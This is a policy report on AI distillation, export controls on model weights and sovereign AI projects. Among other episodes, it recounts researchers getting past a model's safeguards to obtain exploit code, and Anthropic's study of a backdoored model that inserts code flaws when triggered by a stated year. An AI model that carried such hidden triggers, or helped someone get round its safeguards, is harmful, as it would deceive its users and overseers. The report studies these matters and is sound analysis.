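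The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. They may be right, but DeepSeek said when it published the figure that it covers only the final training run of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company wrote that its base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models but said it had not added them deliberately. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned to reason by copying OpenAI's examples. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called a House committee's claims about DeepSeek "groundless". Neither reply covers the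 campaigns that the agencies date to 2026.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has since adopted much of the agencies' view. A joint report it published in November attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report adds that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, a supply that monitoring accounts would not cut off.

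### How much a copier gets

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains one of the clearest public measurements of how much ability a model can gain from a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself, which has about twenty times as many parameters. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model with a long course of reinforcement learning and no teacher model, it solved only 47 per cent.

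When a program can check the answers to a skill's tasks, a student model can quickly get most of the way to its teacher's level. Copying works less well for other skills. Models distilled through queries alone typically fall well short of the original, according to Brown and colleagues. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the White House memo claims only that distilled models appear comparable "on select benchmarks". That would fit Epoch AI's finding that open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, though tuning models for the public tests would have the same effect.

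Obscure facts probably transfer worst, because the student model needs enough parameters to store them and whoever is copying the original would have to think to ask about each one.

A copier who uses distillation must also still pay for most of the pretraining. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 32 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4, so one pass over them would take about a thousandth of the arithmetic. Even at the 125 dollars per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview's output, the whole set would have cost only 4 million dollars, and output from older models cost far less.

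So distillation cannot be the core of these companies' work in the sense of using most of their computing power. All six needed large clusters to produce a model capable enough to benefit from distillation. At the House hearing, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was asked whether distillation was the most significant threat, and he called it a major issue alongside access to computing power.

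The saving comes in the work around the main training run. A developer without a teacher model has to pay experts to write good answers or find them by trial and error, generating many bad ones along the way. It also has to discover which kinds of training data help. Final training runs are a minority of a developer's research spending, so there is plenty of room for savings. The saving grows as developers put more of their effort into post-training, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

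Providers can make the copied answers less useful. Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning in place of the original. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase the remarks Claude writes between steps of a task. To measure the effect, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on its own transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what these models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. If the advisory is right about K3, Moonshot got a significant amount of data from Fable 5, the only model with both defences.

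NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The last measure could harm an honest customer whom the provider mistook for a copier, and who would have no way to tell that the answers had become worse.

As providers close off distillation and check their customers more strictly, stealing the file becomes more attractive by comparison, as Anthropic acknowledges in its August report.

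A stolen file would work at once for anyone with a server. Distillation helps only those who already have a good model and the chips to improve it, which in practice means large companies, and it gives them part of the original model's ability some time after that model's customers have it. Guarding the file therefore still keeps the original model away from terrorists and criminals. But several of the companies in the advisory publish their weights. Anyone can now download a file containing whatever Moonshot learned from Fable 5, and producing it did not require stealing Anthropic's file.

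## How export law has tried to treat weights

Governments already control exports of AI chips, so export law is the obvious tool to try on weights. To use it, they have to decide how to classify a weight file and which acts count as exporting it. The United States has tried twice since January 2025, with a different scope each time, and has dropped both attempts. China published its own draft in October 2026.

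### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American export rules for civilian goods with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Several terms in the EAR have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning in the regulations | Example from AI |
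|---|---|---|
| Item | Any commodity, software or technology | A chip, a training program, design notes |
| Technology | Information needed to develop, produce or use another item | Instructions for making a controlled chip |
| Source code | A program in the form programmers write | The code that trains a model |
| Object code | The compiled form that a computer runs | An installed program for running models |
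| Release | Letting a foreign person see or learn about an item in a way that reveals technology or source code | Showing training code to a visitor |
| Deemed export | A release inside the United States, which counts as an export to the person's home country | Showing the same code to a Canadian employee in San Francisco |
| Published | Available to the public with no restriction on passing it on | An open-weight model |

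Weights don't fit these categories neatly. They are most like a compiled program, which would make them object code. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, so a developer could then give weights to any foreign employee in the United States without a licence, though it might still need one to send them abroad. Most lawyers who have written about the question treat weights as technology instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers access to them "probably a technology release".

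An American developer that copies its weights to a data centre in Germany has exported them. If a customer in Germany instead queries the same model over the internet, then on the traditional reading nothing controlled has left the country. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that all three opinions are still on the BIS website.

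A company may need permission to send its weights to one foreign customer, but it can upload them for anyone to download without permission, because the weights then count as published and the export regulations no longer cover them.

Commerce could try to narrow this exclusion. It has long attached conditions to published encryption code, and since 2020 it has controlled files for 3D-printing gun parts even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would probably be challenged in court, where both sides would start from two encryption cases.

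### Code as speech and code as a tool

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code, and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. According to the legal site Lawfare, the majority held that the Snuffle code was expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it, whatever else it could do. The majority did not try to define when a program's function would outweigh its expression.

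The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the case ended before that panel ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing the code, but that he might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In 2000 an appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but that the government may still regulate code because of what the code does.

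Both courts relied on the fact that people read source code. Nobody learns an idea by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, so the cases support protection for weights less strongly than advocates of open models sometimes suppose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, on a Californian safety bill, calls the constitutional objection "quite weak". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

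Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech" because of what developers make them from and how. This argument is more persuasive for a model's answers than for its file, since a file made from speech communicates nothing to the person who stores it.

A government would still be unwise to ignore the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think restricting open release, or even hosted access, would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The majority in Bernstein's case objected to officials' unlimited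 discretion and to the lack of firm deadlines and prompt court review, so a scheme with published standards, a time limit and a quick appeal would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

### The January 2025 rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anyone in any country. It classified these weights as 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

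The Bureau of Industry and Security justified controlling weights by arguing that outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents or work them out for themselves, which may be much easier than training new weights. It applied the licence requirement worldwide because it thought that sending weights even to a trustworthy company in an allied country carried some risk of theft. But it also accepted that American developers might need to keep models on servers abroad to serve foreign customers well.

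The exceptions tried to allow for both concerns by sorting countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies headquartered in the top tier (the United States and 18 close allies) could store the weights in most of the world if their data centres met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. Nobody could export the weights to the bottom tier, which included China and Russia.

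The rule also covered some foreign models. Commerce has long claimed authority over certain foreign goods produced with American technology, and BIS extended that claim to weights that developers abroad trained on controlled chips. This was hard to enforce, because inspectors can't tell from a weight file which chips produced it.

The AI Diffusion Framework required a licence only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that this was ten times the number of operations used to train models such as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass the threshold was Grok-3, which came out a month after the rule.

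### Why training compute stood in for capability

BIS wanted to control capable models, but capability is hard to define in a regulation. A test score depends on which test officials pick and how hard the testers try, and no one can get a score until the model exists. Developers do know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. Larger runs had also produced better models for a decade, and the Biden administration had already used training compute as a proxy for capability in an executive order of October 2023.

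The proxy has aged badly. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, fell at about two-fifths of the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much better model, but its pretraining took only 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, under a tenth of the limit. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used for Kimi K3, but the usual formula for training arithmetic gives the amount K3 would have needed to reach the threshold:

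10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is nearly five times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4, so K3's pretraining very probably stayed under the limit too.

Better training techniques make this worse every year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 by using 10²⁵ a year later, or 10²⁴ the year after that. At the slower rate of 2.8-fold a year, the developer would still need only about an eighth as much computing after two years. The threshold would have kept covering the largest American training runs, whose weights a spy would most want to steal, but it would have missed a growing number of models as capable as those it first covered.

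The exemptions were better designed. Open-weight models needed no licence, and neither did any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS would therefore have stopped controlling a closed model's weights once anyone could download an equally good model. Open-weight models are now three to ten months behind closed ones by most measures, so most closed models would have left the control list within a year of release.

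This also meant that a rival's developers could end the controls on an American company's weights by publishing better ones. That was sensible, since a licence protects nothing if the same ability is available for free, but it left the American rule dependent on decisions made in Beijing and Hangzhou.

BIS had delayed most compliance until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, and that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The administration did not argue that weights were safe to export, or that a licence could not protect them.

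A year later, Mayer Brown described the rule's status as a policy of non-enforcement. Whatever its exact legal standing, no developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The second attempt began with a letter to a single company, Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

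Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

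Commerce calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. It lets officials tell a company privately that a transaction immediately needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and the article calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

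Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce with questions about the order, which they called "a significant new application" of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June.

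Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter he wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had reviewed the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

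Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had in the meantime trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Fortune's reporter called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

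The two sides still disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, says that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. K2.7 is an open-weight model, so if Anthropic is right, the licence requirement kept foreigners from getting help that they could already get from a model anyone can download.

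Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in one evening and later restored access with better filters, but no government could have arranged the same for K2.7.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power settles whether a customer who uses a hosted model has received an export.

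The argument that they have not runs as follows:

1. Inside the United States, only a release of technology or source code to a foreign person counts as a deemed export.
2. A release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly need not do so, and that potential access to technology is not a release.
3. A customer of Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.
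4. So the customer has used the technology without receiving it, as someone does who runs any other program on a remote computer.

The third step has a different result when a company hands over the weight file, because the recipient then has everything needed to run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law. But he points out that a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, since the file never leaves Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

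In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment that BIS needs more authority, though Lutnick assumed in his letter that it already had enough.

The government would probably reply that the distinction between using a model and receiving it is artificial if a Chinese company can acquire much of Claude's ability through distillation, just by questioning it. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code. Under the regulations, giving a compiled program to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it with enough work.

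This comparison is good law but understates the problem, because distillation is a routine engineering method and reconstructing a large program's source code isn't.

Even so, the reply has a weakness that more evidence of distillation would not fix. Under the EAR, information counts as technology because someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any such item. Claude's answers could well be information needed to develop a rival language model. But Commerce was not enforcing a control-list entry that covered rival language models, because a year earlier the administration had abandoned 4E091, the classification that would have supported this argument.

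Distillation also fit the facts poorly. The reported concern was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and a ban on all foreign users is a blunt way to stop companies that already buy access through middlemen.

Under a different theory, if Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build something on the control list, the answer itself may be controlled technology, regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, tested models from four leading American developers. Working with an expert in arms-export rules, the Institute asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers.

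The exclusion for published material would not exempt all such answers, because a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not publication. The developer would probably count as the exporter, even if the user had tricked the model. But this theory justifies controlling only particular answers, and Lutnick's order covered every use of the two models, including harmless ones such as translating a letter.

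According to the Harvard Law Review essay, sanctions law is an even weaker legal basis for controlling weights than the EAR. Treasury already uses emergency powers to ban some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred it from using those powers to restrict "informational materials".

Commerce probably exceeded its authority over ordinary users, though it would have had a strong legal basis for controlling the weights. The procedure also lacked nearly everything that would help a licensing scheme survive a First Amendment challenge, since Anthropic got no published standard, no detailed reasons and no prior hearing. Commerce may have avoided a ruling by lifting the order a week after the lawsuit. Other developers still know that such a letter can arrive on a Friday evening, and most will think hard before refusing a government request.

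### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In the summer of 2026 its officials discussed adding AI models. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators led by the commerce ministry were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the talks also covered training data and chip designs. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, proposals ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

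The draft that followed on 16 October was closer to the light end. The notice from the commerce and science ministries, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The notice excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper.

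China would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some of the prohibited AI technologies, including core technologies of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents for critical infrastructure, defence and central government work. The ban would also cover software that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. Exporting technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws would require a licence.

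China's commerce ministry explained how it would treat models in Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad is an export. A company that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the risk is easier to control, can get an automatic licence. The ministry does not count hosted access through an app, website or programming interface as an export of the model. It also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

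Open-source releases also get an automatic licence, which the ministry says will let companies export almost as soon as they apply. This differs from the exclusion for published technology. Weights that are already public need no licence, but a company about to publish a restricted model would have to apply first. Models on the prohibited list would presumably not get a licence. Beijing would thus learn of each important release beforehand, and could later tell officials to stop issuing licences automatically.

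Companies could comment until 15 November. From the day of the notice until the revised catalogue takes effect, they have to register planned exports of the listed technologies, including deals already under way. The rule applies when they sell a technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreign party. They have to name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

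Officials present all this as routine maintenance aimed at no particular country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats it as part of the contest with Washington. Both accounts can be true. The ministry has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, but it had good reason to add AI in the year Fable 5 was suspended. Officials also promise to remove technologies as they fall behind the state of the art, according to the ministry's answers in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The promise resembles the American exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones.

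### Where the two governments draw the line

| Act | US rule, January 2025 | US letter, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for restricted models, automatic in lower-risk cases |
| Answering a foreign user's prompt | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |
| Publishing weights | Not covered | Not addressed | Automatic licence for restricted models |
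| Passing on published weights | Not covered | Not addressed | Not covered |
| Status | Abandoned May 2025 | Lifted 30 June 2026 | Registration duty since 16 October |

China's draft is closer to the Biden administration's rule than to the American letter from June. Both the draft and the rule control transfers of the weights file but not hosted access, which suits companies that want to sell their models around the world. Compared with the June letter, China's draft would place more requirements on developers that want to publish their weights but interfere far less with those that keep them private.

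The June letter may also have encouraged foreign companies to turn to open-weight models, which worries people who want to guard weights. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to prefer a file nobody could switch off. Lawfare notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day.

Neither the United States nor China has tried to control weights by what they can do. China's prohibited list names malicious code, but its other examples concern a model's training data or the customer it serves. The American rule would not cover a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus if its weights had been published.

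### What is left to control once weights are public

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". He is plainly right about the loss of control, but whether export controls can still work depends on who has the file and what they want to do with it.

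Chips and the machines that make them are the best-established chokepoint. A country still needs huge numbers of chips to use a published model on a national scale or train its successor. An essay in Just Security is fairly pessimistic about export controls when weights are open, but it accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, and that they can buy time without determining who leads.

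Export controls are weaker on rented computing, where American law has the same gap as it does with prompts. On the traditional reading, a Chinese company that uses chips in an American data centre has not received an export. Chinese users appear to rent a great deal of computing power this way, so the Remote Access Security Act could matter more for chips than for models like Fable 5. A provider required to check its customers could refuse a large one that the government has named.

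It would have much more trouble with a small group. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only one server, which cost about 9,000 dollars to rent for a week at November's spot price. Neither the customer nor the computation would look unusual to the provider, which could inspect the work only by giving up the privacy it promises its other customers. A group with a little more money could buy the server instead of renting it.

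Governments could also regulate the companies that offer access to published models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and argues that these companies are better placed to deal with misuse. They can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as the developers of closed models do. This would help with careless criminals who use a hosted service for convenience, but anyone with dangerous plans can download the file instead. Blocking downloads would do little, since people can share copies directly, as they did with Mixtral.

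Khawam's thesis therefore holds up well for rival states and large companies, but badly for a handful of people with one server. Controls can only be effective against such a group before the weights are published. American law currently does little at that stage, because publishing weights takes them out of the EAR. Congress could change that by creating a licensing scheme with clear standards and quick review, which might survive in court if weights turn out not to be speech.

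But the best open-weight models are Chinese. When Moonshot releases a model online from Beijing, nothing leaves the United States, so American export law doesn't directly apply to the release, but Chinese export law does. China's draft would let officials examine a restricted model before anyone can download it, which is the only time a refusal would work. But the ministry says it plans to approve open-source releases automatically.

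## What countries gain from sharing weights and from holding copies

The loss of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave foreign governments a reason to want weights of their own. Countries that receive weights and countries that publish them gain different things, and the gains to receiving countries are easier to assess.

### What a local copy adds

A government that runs a model on its own machines can use it without an internet connection and keep its documents inside the country. It can fine-tune the model for its own language or laws, and no foreign government can switch the model off. The government running the model can also keep the same version as long as it likes, whereas a company hosting a model can change or retire it at any time.

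The Swiss canton of Ticino wanted a machine translator for confidential documents that it could not comfortably send to a foreign company, so it fine-tuned Apertus, a model Switzerland had trained from scratch. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton's version translates these documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

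Whoever runs the model also has to do the provider's work. The think tank CFG points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that weights come without the deployment systems, safety tools and compliance paperwork that closed providers sell with theirs, and that Europe already struggles to keep the engineers who could build them. CNAS (2026) adds that controlling where a machine is located does not guarantee continuity in a crisis, and that large American providers can often offer a more resilient service. This is true of fires and power cuts, but much less so of a dispute with the US government.

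### Reactions to the June shutdown

According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. The Next Web (2026) reported that the European Union negotiated for access with the White House instead of with Anthropic.

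*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from across Europe. A British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. A German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter of Oxford thought Europe should build smaller, more efficient models rather than try to match American ones. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for Europe to have its own computing power, do its own frontier research and recruit engineers from abroad.

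Companies in Asia drew similar conclusions. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the founder of the Korean start-up Upstage calling AI a "strategic national asset". Shares in Z.ai rose more than 30 per cent in a day after it released an open-weight model. Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, and the Commerce Department could cut off that access with the same kind of letter.

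IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. It thinks officials used export law because they had no other tool available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. IAPP is probably right about Washington's motives, but a hospital that depends on a model still has to plan for losing it.

It is too early to say how much the shutdown changed what governments do, as opposed to what they say. CNAS counts 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Governments started 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so the increase was well under way before the order.

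### National models built on foreign weights

Most of these projects build data centres. Of the roughly 63 that produce models, 25 disclose which existing model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Another 21 train from scratch.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown as of January 2026, when 23 projects disclosed a base model. Some use more than one, for a total of 36 uses.

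| Base model | Developer's country | Uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | United States | 14 | Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE, Chile's Latam-GPT |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 | Poland's PLLuM, Bulgaria's BgGPT |
| Gemma | United States | 6 | |
| Qwen | China | 5 | Singapore's SEA-LION, the UAE's K2-Think |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | United States | 3 | |
| Other | | 1 | |

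SEA-LION, a government-funded family of models for Southeast Asian languages, shows what such a project involves. One version, which AI Singapore released in November 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained that model on about 36 trillion tokens. AI Singapore added about 100 billion tokens of text in the region's languages. The usual formula for training arithmetic gives:

Alibaba's training: 6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

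AI Singapore's addition: 6 × 32.8 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

The added training took about 1/360 of the computation used to train the base model. If the chips ran as fast as those in Meta's Llama 3.1 run and cost 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour each, the added training would have cost 24,000 to 48,000 dollars, compared with 9 to 17 million for Alibaba's training of the base model. The actual cost was certainly higher, because it included collecting and cleaning the text, running trials and testing the result. Singapore set aside 70 million Singapore dollars for its whole language-model programme in 2023.

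The finished model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore also runs that test, so the ranking deserves some caution. Still, a small public body had evidently obtained a useful model for languages that Silicon Valley companies had neglected.

Training from scratch costs far more. CNAS lists South Korea's A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, as using between 1,024 and 1,536 NVIDIA H200 chips for about 73 days, which would cost 3 to 8 million dollars at the same hourly prices. Most governments could afford that, but CNAS judges that all the national models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

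Almost no national projects used Chinese base models before 2025, but projects in six countries now do. The UAE released K2-Think, which it built on Qwen 2.5, only months after announcing a huge data-centre project with American companies. Its government was evidently willing to combine American chips with Chinese weights.

### What a holder still depends on

NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. A country that moves from hosted access to its own data centre therefore stops relying on one American supplier but becomes more dependent on another. Losing chip exports would take longer to hurt the country than losing hosted access, because installed chips would keep working, but the country would have trouble replacing or adding to them.

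The US government can also apply pressure before a system is running. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI service using DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

Countries that hold copies also depend on the developer for updates, because only the developer can decide to publish a successor. Chavez reports that Meta considers its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach for Qwen. More than half the uses in the table are built on models from these two companies.

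The holder also inherits whatever the developer trained into the model. CAISI, an American government centre, tested DeepSeek's models and found them on average twelve times more vulnerable to jailbreaking than comparable American ones, according to The Decoder. Some Chinese models also avoid or slant political subjects, though ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* concludes that this has not put foreign users off. The holder can use fine-tuning to correct biases it knows about.

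Hidden behaviour is harder to find and remove. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a test model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a major developer has hidden such behaviour in a released model, but a ministry that fine-tunes a foreign base model has no reliable way to rule it out.

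### Copies in military hands

Armed forces have an especially strong reason to want weights on their own premises. Their classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so any model used on those networks has to run inside them.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share the model with scientists at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By the end of the year, OpenAI's models were running on Venado. This was unusual for a company that keeps its weights closed, because it had to put the file on a machine it did not own.

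The military does not always control the models on its classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was in use on such networks when the company refused to lift its ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. DW reports that the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and threatening to cancel contracts. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks is closer to hosted access than to owning a copy, because the models run in a secure cloud and OpenAI operates the safety systems around them.

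If the model had been open-weight, no company could have refused. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* had already suggested in 2024 that the Defense Department might benefit from a varied supply of open models.

Rival armies can also use openly released weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its terms. It added that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

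CFG cites this episode as evidence that licence terms offer little practical security once weights are public, and that seems right. The episode is much weaker evidence that Llama made the Chinese military stronger. The source was a research paper that did not show any unit using the model, and the model was small even by the standards of the time.

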